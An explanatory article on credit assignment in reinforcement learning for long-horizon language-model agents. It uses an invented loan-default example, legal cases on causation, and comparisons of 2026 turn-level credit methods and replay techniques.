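# Credit assignment for long-horizon AI agents when the causes of an outcome are disputed

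## The problem and an example

Credit assignment means deciding how much each action contributed to an outcome. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trial, error and feedback. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that every success in a long task depends on a vast number of internal decisions. For example, when a chess program loses a game, the result alone does not show which move caused the loss.

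The problem is harder outside chess. An AI agent today is usually a large language model that works through a task over many steps, searching, writing, running other software and talking to people. Other people and systems act at the same time, and the effects of the agent's actions may take months to appear. Judging the agent then requires separating its contribution from everyone else's and from luck, without seeing what would have happened had it acted differently.

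In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action, and may receive a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions, and any rewards recorded during one task. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. They add that in most real decision problems the feedback is noisy and late and carries little information about causes, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

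According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), language-model agents in training commonly take between ten and more than a hundred turns per task, and one trajectory often runs to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens (word fragments). The reward typically comes once, at the end. The crudest methods apply that reward equally to every step, so when a task fails, a wrong move at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct moves after it. This setting is still fairly easy, because the task ends when the agent stops and something can check the answer. Assigning credit is harder when a person acts on an agent's advice and the result shows up in a bank account a year later, because the trajectory ended long before and leaves out most of what affected the result.

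### A loan default

In an invented example, a user tells an AI assistant about being unhappy at work. The assistant advises quitting, and the user quits (Q). A bank's sales agent then sells the user a loan (L), and later the user's industry slumps (S). The user defaults a year later if at least two of these three events happen. Here all three happen, so the user defaults. At the time of the advice, the loan has a probability of 0.5 and the slump 0.2, independently of each other and of whether the user quits.

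The case also assumes that the user would have stayed in the job without the advice, so that Q can stand for the advice and the resignation together. In real life, that assumption needs its own evidence. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those people reported having followed its advice, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had talked with it about their hobbies. These figures are also self-reported, and someone who had already decided to resign can honestly report having followed advice to resign.

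Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured a decision directly. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations were similar across the three groups. The experiment shows that people can think highly of advice that doesn't change their choices, though one donation experiment cannot settle how people decide about their jobs.

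With the assumption in place, the risk figures follow from four possible combinations of loan and slump.

| Loan and slump | Probability | If the user quits | If the user stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 | Default | Default |
| Loan only | 0.4 | Default | No default |
| Slump only | 0.1 | Default | No default |
| Neither | 0.4 | No default | No default |

Quitting leads to default in the first three rows, which have a total probability of 0.6. Staying leads to default only in the first row, which has a probability of 0.1. So on the day of the advice, quitting raised the risk of default from 0.1 to 0.6.

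Now look back from the day of the default. A counterfactual is what would have happened had some action or event been different, and a structural causal model is a way to compute one. It is a set of equations, each stating how one variable depends on others. With 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, the equation for default (D) is:

D = 1 if Q + L + S ≥ 2, and D = 0 otherwise.

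Halpern (2018) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that we can find out what would have happened without an event by replacing that event's equation with a fixed value, keeping the rest of the model unchanged, and solving it again. Setting Q to 0 leaves L + S = 2, and the user still defaults.

That calculation is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, the lawsuits in which people seek compensation for harm. The resignation, the loan and the slump all fail the test. The loan fails, for example, because the resignation and the slump were enough together to produce the default. Under this test, then, the default has no cause. Philosophers call this situation, in which more causes are present than the outcome needed, overdetermination.

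### Three questions about one default

The figures measure different things, so they are consistent. Suppose the assistant gives the same advice to 100 such users and all of them quit. On average, 60 will default. Of those, 50 would not have defaulted if they had stayed. The other 10, including the user in this case, would have defaulted anyway because the loan and the slump both affected them.

The rise from 0.1 to 0.6 is a causal effect, the average difference an action makes over many cases. It is a separate question whether quitting was an actual cause of this particular default, meaning an event that helped bring it about. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) argues that statisticians too often confuse the two, and illustrates the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them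 diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court held that they hadn't proven the first claim for the three lower doses, and left it open for the highest. It found the second claim unproven in both test cases, and Pfizer won.

More data would not necessarily have shown that the drug caused a particular woman's illness. When a woman is deciding whether to take the drug, records of similar patients help her forecast what will happen. Dawid and Musio point out that once she has taken it and fallen ill, both events are known, and the uncertainty is about whether one caused the other. That depends on what would have happened if she had not taken the drug, which nobody can observe.

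Responsibility is a separate question. Halpern's example is a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not deserve blame if they had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. In law, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor did know. In the loan case, responsibility depends on whether the user had mentioned money troubles, whether the assistant asked about savings before recommending anything, and whether the bank checked for an income. The equation for D includes none of these facts. The slump contributed as much to the sum as either of the other causes, but there is nobody to hold responsible for it.

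### Who needs the answer

Which question matters depends on the asker's purpose. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) broadly distinguishes attribution, which helps people understand an effect that has already occurred, from average effects, which are the better guide to future action.

A developer training the assistant is on the forward-looking side. Training needs a signal that is right on average, and it can tolerate odd results in single cases as long as they are not all skewed in the same direction. Suppose the developer could score each of the hundred users 1 if the advice made the difference between default and no default, and 0 if it did not. The user in this case scores 0 and fifty others score 1, so the average is 0.5, which is exactly the causal effect. This user's 0 does not bias the average, but a lopsided sample would. If the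 developer heard back only from users who never took a loan, they would find that quitting raised those users' risk from 0 to 0.2 and estimate the effect as 0.2 instead of 0.5.

An overseer watches an agent at work and can stop or correct it, but cannot wait a year to see who defaults. The overseer has to decide whether to allow or block the advice based on a forecast from what is known that day. Details that a developer can average over may then be decisive. Quitting raises the risk from 0.2 to 1 if the user has already signed for the loan, but only from 0 to 0.2 if the user has no loan and will not get one. An overseer might therefore do better to make the assistant ask about debts than to ban advice about quitting altogether.

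A post-incident reviewer needs to reach a finding about one case that will withstand a challenge. The average effect is not enough by itself, because the assistant's developer can reply that the other 99 users are irrelevant. The reviewer has to choose a comparison and a standard of causation, then show from the evidence that this case meets that standard.

Problems arise when one party relies on an answer meant for another. A reviewer who applies the but-for test will correctly report that this user would have defaulted anyway. If the developer concludes from this that nothing is wrong with the advice, the assistant will keep giving it, and half of the users who take it will default when they could have avoided it.

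### Why people dispute the answer

Part of the difficulty is that the missing comparison is also unspecified. Zhang defines the credit of an action as the expected difference in reward between that action and a stated alternative from the same situation, and warns that a different alternative yields a different quantity. Dawid and Musio find the same ambiguity in the Lipitor case. If the woman had not taken 80 mg a day for three years, she might have taken 40 mg, stopped after two years, or never started.

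In the loan case, the assistant passes or fails the same test on the same facts, depending on what it should have advised. Compared with advice to stay in the job, its advice made no difference, because the loan and the slump would have led to default anyway. But if it should have advised the user to stay in the job and not to borrow, and the user would have listened, then its advice did make a difference, because the slump alone would not have caused a default.

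We also have to decide what the alternative world is like. Dawid and Musio discuss the American states that sued tobacco companies to recover the extra health service costs caused by hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine people living exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed "a matter of imagination rather than science".

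According to Halpern, disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about which equations describe the world. In the loan case, one could dispute the equations that make the loan independent of the resignation. Suppose the bank's agent called only people who had just left their jobs. Then without the resignation there would have been no loan, only the slump, and quitting would pass the but-for test after all. A lawyer for the user would look for evidence of this in the bank's call lists.

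People also disagree about what counts as normal. If none of a hospital's hundred doctors treats a patient, all hundred omissions are alike in the equations, yet most people would name only the doctor assigned to the patient as a cause. Halpern handles this by ranking situations from more to less normal, and concedes that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom, since a suitable ranking can defeat any causal claim. The bank and the user's lawyer are each choosing a baseline, not measuring one. The bank will argue that selling loans is what banks do, and that the abnormal event was resigning with no other job in hand. The lawyer will argue that the abnormal event was lending to someone without a salary.

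The people choosing which cause to blame usually have something to lose. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the companies made one argument about average effects, that no scientific proof connects social media with mental illness, and another about her alone, that her medical records described abuse at home and her therapist had never noted social media as a factor. The jurors had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles and whether the design of the apps was to blame, not whether the companies had created those troubles. They awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of it to Meta, which responded that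 teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

The sum is trivial for companies of that size. But the trial was a test case for about 2,000 other lawsuits, so both sides have a strong reason to keep arguing about what caused one young woman's depression. Meta appealed, and YouTube had done the same by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

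## How reinforcement learning spreads credit over time

A developer who trains an agent needs to know the average effect of its actions. Reinforcement learning has standard tools for estimating that effect when the reward arrives late, and the newer methods for language-model agents build on these tools.

### Return, value and advantage

Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the task. Developers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

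Zₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.37, and a reward 1,000 steps away by about 0.00004. If a default in the loan case brings a reward of −1 and each step is one day, a default a year later counts as only −0.026 on the day of the advice. If the user's thanks gave the assistant a reward of 0.03 that same day, the advice would have a positive total discounted reward even if it made default certain.

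The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state under the agent's current policy. The action value, q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a there and then follows its policy. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which is how much better an action is expected to do than the policy's average choice in the same state:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

In the loan case, suppose that there is no discounting, the assistant advises quitting and staying equally often, and users always follow the advice. Quitting has a value of −0.6 and staying has a value of −0.1, so the state's value is their average, −0.35. The advantage of quitting is −0.25 and the advantage of staying is +0.25. The difference is 0.5, the same causal effect as before.

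The advantage also depends on how often the assistant advises quitting. If it does so 90% of the time, the state's value falls to −0.55 and the advantage of advising quitting is only −0.05. If it always does so, the advantage is exactly 0, although the advice is just as harmful. An advantage near zero can therefore mean either that an action is harmless or that the agent almost always takes it.

### Learning from the next step

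In practice nobody knows these values, and the agent has to estimate them from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by comparing the estimates for two neighbouring states. The TD error is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

After each step, the algorithm adds a small fraction of the error to V(sₜ). Pignatelli and colleagues explain why repeating this kind of update works. When the expected rewards and next states are known exactly, each full round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. This guarantee disappears at γ = 1, which is one reason to discount.

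Here are the TD errors in the loan case, without discounting, for a learner that has learned the correct values and can observe every event.

| Event | Value before | Reward | Value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user quits | −0.35 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.25 |
| The user takes the loan | −0.6 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| The industry slumps | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The user defaults | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

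The errors add up to −0.65, which is the return of −1 minus the starting value of −0.35. The loan gets the largest share because it made default certain. The slump gets nothing, but only because it came last. If it had come before the loan, it would have received the −0.4 and the loan would have received nothing. Shapley values, which a later section covers, avoid this dependence on order by averaging over the possible orders. A more basic problem is that a real assistant's record contains neither the loan nor the slump.

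TD learning is also slow when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and every estimate starts at 0. The first run changes only the estimate for the last step, the second run also changes the one before it, and the estimate for the first step does not change until the 1,000th run.

Eligibility traces speed up the spread of credit to earlier states. Each state has a trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is then multiplied by γλ at every step, where γ is the discount factor and λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. When a TD error occurs, the algorithm updates all the states at once, each in proportion to its trace, so one surprising reward can change the estimates for many earlier states.

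A closely related formula, generalized advantage estimation, applies the same weights to later TD errors in order to estimate the advantage of an action:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the next step counts, so the estimate is steady but wrong whenever the learned values are wrong. At λ = 1, the learned values between the action and the end cancel out, leaving the actual return minus the learned value of the state where the action was taken. For λ between 0 and 1, the weight on later errors shrinks quickly with distance. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.002.

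### Why full credit is right on average but noisy

The simplest approach is to give every action the whole return that followed it, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average return. In the loan case, the advice scores −1 + 0.35 = −0.65 if the user quits and defaults, and +0.35 if the user quits and does not default. Since 60% of users who quit go on to default, the average score is −0.25. This equals the advantage of quitting, so the method is unbiased even though no individual score is correct.

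But everything else the assistant did in the conversation gets the same score. Suppose it also chose at random between two greetings, neither of which affects anyone's finances. Over enough conversations, the scores for both greetings average out to zero. With only 50 conversations per greeting, though, chance alone could easily produce a 10-percentage-point gap between their default rates. To reduce the typical chance gap to 1 point, the developer would need about 9,000 conversations.

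A longer task has more irrelevant actions, and each one gets some of the noise. Zhang points out that the amount of noise can't be calculated from the task's length alone, because it also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related. Zhang cites one study in which agents trained on a single final reward fell into repeating safe behaviour, a failure known as the "echo trap".

### Two ideas from 2019

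Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2019, estimates how likely each action was, given what happened later. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which divides the action's probability in hindsight by its original probability under the policy and multiplies the later reward by that ratio. In the loan case, if the assistant advises 100 users to quit and 100 to stay, 60 of the first group and 10 of the second default. Among defaulters, the probability that the assistant advised quitting is therefore 60/70, or 0.86, against an original probability of 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.71. Multiplying by the overall default rate of 0.35 and the reward of −1 gives the correct value of −0.6. The greetings are as common among defaulters as among everyone else, so their ratio is 1 and they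 get no credit or blame. The original method has to train a separate model to estimate the hindsight probabilities, and errors in that model become errors in the credit.

RUDDER, by Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues, also dates from 2019. As Zhang describes it, a neural network reads the run step by step and learns to predict the final return from what has happened so far. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction. In the loan case, perfect predictions would go from −0.35 to −0.6 to −1, giving the same credits as the table above. The network learns directly from final returns, so information about the outcome does not have to be passed back one state at a time. However, a step can change the prediction without changing the outcome. If the user later mentions a final demand from the bank, the predicted return drops at that message, although the message only revealed trouble that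 already existed.

### One score for the whole run

Both TD learning and generalized advantage estimation need a good estimate of value. For a language model, that usually means training a second large network to judge unfinished texts of many thousands of tokens, which Zhang calls notoriously difficult. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each run's reward with the group's:

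Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent has to find the year a bridge opened, and makes four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the wrong bridge, noticed, then found the right page and answered correctly | 1 | +1 |
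| 2 | Found the right page, but gave the year construction began | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Never found the right page | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Found the right page and answered correctly | 1 | +1 |

The search for the wrong bridge in run 1 gets +1, just like the search that found the answer. The good search in run 2 gets −1, just like the misreading that made the run fail. Bad searches should turn up more often in failed runs and so get lower scores on average, but only over many groups. When all four runs succeed or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

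Another weakness, identified by Tan and colleagues, is that GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task, even after the agent's chances of success have changed. An agent that has already found the right page should do much better than that average, so a careless step from there should be compared with a higher baseline.

GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. These are easy to get for a question about a bridge, but not for a user's decision to quit a job, which can't be repeated under the same conditions. A developer could compare different users instead, but would have to show that they were alike in the ways that matter, which the next section discusses.

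### Finer signals in 2026

Four methods from 2026 still compare whole runs but add information about individual turns. A turn is one response by the model, together with any tool call it makes and that call's result.

**HCAPO** (hindsight credit assignment policy optimization), by Tan and colleagues, uses the language model to estimate hindsight probabilities. After a run, the algorithm adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. It divides each probability by the run's average and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. It then multiplies this by the discounted reward, standardises the product, and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The scoring step takes about 8.3% of training time, because the model only has to score existing text.

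The 2019 method divides by the action's original probability, so a routine action that the agent would have taken anyway gets no extra credit. HCAPO divides by the run's average instead, so such an action can get extra credit because it looks probable compared with the other actions in the run. HCAPO's scores also missed some necessary steps. In a simulated household, the model scored cleaning an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a container first. Giving each step a share of the next step's credit raised the larger model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%. Zhang warns more generally that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution.

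**TRACE**, which Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, developed for search agents, measures progress towards a known answer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The gap d is the negative of the average log-probability per token of that answer, plus a small constant. The credit for a tool call is a TD error:

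δ = log(gap before the call / gap after the call)

The agent earns log 2, or about 0.69, for halving the gap, whether from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The total of these credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't earn more by making redundant calls. Since a search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, each turn also receives some credit for progress in the next two. When credit was shared over the longest range tested, accuracy fell to 28.9%, below the 30.0% of plain GRPO.

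*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces **GACA**, which mixes the usual score for the whole run with a score for each step. GACA calculates the step score by comparing the rewards that followed when the agent saw exactly the same thing in different runs. It gives the step score more weight where the model's response was more surprising than usual for that run, as measured by the probabilities the model gave its own words. The weight is 0.75 for a response of average surprise and 1 for a response at least twice as surprising.

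The idea is that a surprising response tends to mark a real choice. In a sample of 32 pairs of moments, fresh responses from the model disagreed about the action 18% of the time at the more surprising moments and 10% at the less surprising ones. This still measures the model's uncertainty, so it can miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

**Self-Credit** (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, uses the agent's own notes to assign credit. When a run gets too long for the model to read at once, the model replaces the earlier text with a summary that cites the turns containing crucial evidence. Self-Credit uses these citations as a first guess at credit, then checks them against other runs of the same task, because otherwise the agent could cite every turn and learn nothing about which ones mattered. In a successful run, a cited turn gets extra credit, and more if at least two successful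 runs and no failed ones cite something similar. It loses the extra credit if failed runs cite it too. In a failed run, a turn can get a larger penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful ones cite it.

These corrections are modest in the bridge example. In run 2, GACA can compare the misreading with what the agent did on the same page in runs 1 and 4. At average surprise and without discounting, the misreading gets about −1.3, while the good search stays at −1. TRACE gives the good search some positive credit, but with the published weights this only partly offsets the −1. HCAPO multiplies its hindsight scores by the reward, which is 0 in a failed run, so the differences between steps vanish. Self-Credit can avoid adding a penalty to the good search, but leaves it at −1.

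The bad search in run 1 keeps its positive credit under all four methods. HCAPO removes negative corrections from successful runs, and Self-Credit only multiplies a positive number by 1 or more. Training can still favour better searches if they get larger positive scores, because making one action more probable makes the others less probable.

### What the gains amount to

Researchers tested these methods mainly in three environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld is a simulated household that the agent explores through text, and BrowseComp-Plus is a set of hard questions that the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. The models are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

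| Method | Test | Parameters | GRPO | New method | Source of the GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 73.8% | Earlier paper |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% | Earlier paper |
| GACA | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 83.6% | Earlier paper |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 98.2% | Earlier paper |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion | 30.0% | 35.6% | Same study |
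| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion | 36.4% | 42.6% | Same study |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 8 billion | 27.7% | 40.6% | Same study, without summaries |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | Same study, without summaries |

HCAPO improves results by 7.7 percentage points on WebShop and 13.8 on ALFWorld. It beats GiGPO, a 2025 method that also compares steps taken from identical situations, by only 1.0 and 0.6 points.

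Some of the larger gains come mostly from factors other than credit assignment. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GACA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, 24 points above the published GRPO score of 72.8%. But when the researchers used only the whole-run score in their own training setup, they got 85.9%, so more than half of the 24 points came from other differences. Tests in that setup also give some support to the surprise measure. When the researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.5%, below the 93.1% they got from a fixed half-and-half mixture.

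Self-Credit has a similar complication, because the GRPO agents in that study could not summarise their work. SUPO, which uses summaries but gives every turn equal credit, scored 32.1% with the smaller model and 36.9% with the larger one. Self-Credit's gains are about 13 points over GRPO, but only 8.5 and 10.1 over SUPO. The test also had only 83 questions. TRACE has the cleanest comparison with GRPO because both sides used the same model, data, tools and final reward, and it gained 5.6 and 6.2 points. The matched comparisons suggest that finer credit adds roughly 6 to 11 points on these tests, which is useful but less than the headline gains.

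### The gap in scale

Most of the tests use short tasks. Zhang puts typical WebShop and ALFWorld tasks at 5 to 20 turns and tasks on WebArena, a test of web browsing, at 10 to 30. HCAPO's experiments allowed at most 15 steps on WebShop and 50 on ALFWorld, and the trained agent finished a WebShop task in about 6 steps. The search studies use longer tasks. Self-Credit's agents averaged 38 or 39 turns, and TRACE allowed up to 60 tool calls in training. By comparison, Zhang puts software repair at 20 to more than 100 turns and operating a computer at 50 to 100.

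Settings that work on short tasks may not work on long ones. HCAPO uses a discount of 0.95 per step, so a reward 15 steps away counts for 0.46 of its full value, but one 100 steps away counts for only 0.006. GACA depends on the agent seeing exactly the same thing in several runs, which is common in a simulated kitchen but rare in a conversation with a person.

Other recent work has not closed the gap. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a run in two, tries several endings from the point where the first part stopped, and credits the first part according to how many succeed. This measures the agent's chance of success directly, but it works only if a task can be restarted from the middle. The paper again tests on ALFWorld and WebShop.

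A larger difference is that a program can check the result of every one of these tests. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion for completion. The turn-level methods depend on that criterion. HCAPO needs a successful outcome to put in the prompt, TRACE needs a short correct answer, and GACA and Self-Credit need a way to tell which runs went well. Tao and colleagues doubt that their measure of progress would work for open-ended requests, where no single answer is correct.

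Career advice has no such criterion. A bank can record whether the user defaulted, but only a year later, and a user who defaults may still be glad to have left a miserable job. Developers who cannot wait for the outcome, or cannot agree on how to score it, may instead train the assistant on the user's immediate approval. A later section covers the consequences.

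## When records cannot show what an action caused

Suppose the developer of the career assistant waits a year and records which users defaulted. Each record pairs a piece of advice with an outcome but doesn't show what would have happened under different advice. Whether anyone can estimate that depends on how the assistant selected its advice and how much of the original situation the developer can recreate.

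### The difference that credit should measure

As a formula, Zhang's definition of credit is:

Δ(q; ρ) = E[R(a) − R(a′) | z, a′ ~ q, ρ]

Here E is the average over chance, R(a) is the reward of a run in which the agent takes the action a, R(a′) is the reward when it takes an alternative a′, and q is the rule that picks the alternative. Both runs start from the same state z, which includes everything that can affect the result, recorded or not. Both also continue under the same conditions ρ (rho), which cover the agent's later behaviour, the horizon (how long to wait before scoring), the scoring method and the role of chance.

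The credit depends on both these conditions and the alternative. In the loan case, with a reward of −1 for a default, the credit for advising the user to quit could be any of the following.

| Alternative | Later conduct | Horizon | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise staying | Assistant never mentions loans | One year | −0.5 |
| Advise quitting or staying, with equal probability | Assistant never mentions loans | One year | −0.25 |
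| Advise staying | Assistant never mentions loans | Six months | 0 |
| Advise staying | Assistant talks every user out of the loan | One year | −0.2 |
| Advise staying | Assistant talks every user into the loan | One year | −0.8 |

The six-month figure is 0 because nobody defaults that early. In the last two rows, the same advice does four times as much harm when the assistant later encourages borrowing as when it discourages borrowing.

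In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to have a stronger model review a customer-service agent's tool calls. The value of reviewing one order cancellation depends on whether later calls are also reviewed, so they defined one effect for when later reviews are random and another for when there are none. A policy of reviewing every cancellation needs its own estimate, because an early review can change which calls the agent makes afterwards.

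Chance in later steps can make a useless step appear to matter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example with four steps that each produce a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. Step 2 is a lookup that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and step 4 copies its result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The final score is the average of steps 2 and 4. In one run both produce a 1, so the score is 1. Redrawing step 1 and everything after it gives an average score of 0.5, and so does redrawing step 2 and everything after it. Both steps therefore appear to be worth 0.5, the drop from the original score.

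The mistake is to compare an average over new random outcomes with a single lucky run. Zhang's formula avoids this by averaging over chance in both branches, which gives step 1 a credit of 0 and step 2 a credit of 0.45. Mahale instead reuses the original random outcomes in the later steps. Step 1 still gets 0, but step 2 also gets 0 in the 10% of runs where step 4 reverses the lookup, because the score is then 0.5 either way.

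### Running both branches from the same state

Zhang proves that a developer who can restore the state can estimate this difference, Δ, without bias. The developer returns to the moment before the action, takes the original action in one branch and the alternative in the other, and lets both continue under the same conditions. The estimate is the average difference in reward over many such pairs. Whether the two branches share random numbers or draw new ones affects only how noisy the estimate is.

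In the bridge example, restoration could correct the positive credit for the bad search in run 1. The developer could go back to just before that search and run 100 continuations with it and 100 with a search for the right bridge. If 50 of the first group and 70 of the second succeeded, the bad search's credit would be −0.2.

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search a codebase for the files that need changing. They ran the agents eight times from each of 190 points in 38 tasks, which took 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For a pass-or-fail task with a success rate near one half, an effect estimated from eight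 runs per branch has a typical error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points takes 200 runs per branch for every step the developer wants to score.

### A coin missing from the log

Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang shows this with an example in which a hidden coin decides the agent's action. The visible text before the action is always the same, and the reward is always 1.

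Suppose half of the assistant's users work for companies that are about to close. The assistant learns which companies from a news feed that the log doesn't store. It advises those users to quit and everyone else to stay, and they all follow the advice. The reward is 1 for each user who is solvent a year later, and every user is.

Two worlds would produce this log. In world A, new jobs are plentiful, so quitting is always safe, but people who stay at a closing company lose their last wages and go broke. In world B, jobs are scarce, so anyone who quits a healthy company goes broke. Companies that close in world B give all their workers generous severance pay, including those who leave early.

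| World | Company | Reward if the user quits | Reward if the user stays | Effect of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closing | **1** | 0 | +1 |
| A | Healthy | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| B | Closing | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| B | Healthy | 0 | **1** | −1 |

The log contains only the rewards in bold, which are the same in both worlds. Yet the average effect of advising people to quit is +1/2 in world A and −1/2 in world B. Comparing the two groups of users gives a difference of 0, which is wrong in both. A million more records would also look the same in both worlds, so no method that uses only the text, the action and the reward can determine which world produced them.

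A more complete log can sometimes help. He and colleagues point out that a language model chooses among possible responses by random sampling. If the log holds everything the model saw, only that sampling determines which response it picks, so each step works like a small experiment. This fails if the agent drops or summarises earlier text without keeping the original, if nobody can reproduce the environment's responses, or if the model nearly always makes the same choice. For example, storing the news feed would expose the hidden coin, but the assistant would still never have advised anyone at a closing company to stay.

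Since August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. But Mahale notes that the logging rules that could support those explanations will not apply until December 2027, because the EU postponed them.

### What a replay restores

The kind of replay that takes the fewest resources feeds the recorded text back into the model and lets it continue. A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, but the same text can produce slightly different predictions because the hardware rounds its sums differently depending on what else it is processing and on whether the text arrives all at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one comes next. A more faithful replay resumes from the intermediate calculations stored during the original run.

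*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared replaying a model from its stored calculations with feeding the text back in, using small models on school maths problems. At points where two tokens were about equally likely, Matteson tried each one and measured how often the final answer was right. Two identical replays from the stored calculations disagreed about whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the cases that counted. Feeding the text back in raised disagreement by a further 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and they roughly cancelled out on average. Averages over many tokens are therefore fairly reliable, but a developer who picks out the "critical" tokens will get a partly different list each time. Software that keeps the rounding consistent removed the disagreement completely.

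An agent also changes files and starts programs, which neither kind of replay undoes. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), restoring an agent's workspace requires both its files and the memory of its running programs, and common tools save only one of the two. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, bans background programs so that it doesn't have to save their memory. Everything that matters is then on disk at the end of each turn, and the system saves the disk together with the matching conversation. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to the remote services that an agent has affected. *Agent libOS* (2026) restores the agent but leaves outside services unchanged.

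None of this can restore a social setting. The developer can resume the assistant exactly where it was, but the user has already resigned and remembers the advice. If the same person were asked again a year later, the bank's plans and the job market would have changed too. A language model could play the user and start afresh each time, but that would measure the effect on the simulated user. Replay is more practical for failed runs inside a company's own software, which a later section covers.

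### What observational data need instead

When nobody can restore the state, the remaining option is to compare different people. **Exchangeability** means that the users who received each kind of advice would have fared equally well, on average, if they had all received the same advice. **Positivity** means that every relevant type of user had some chance of receiving either kind of advice.

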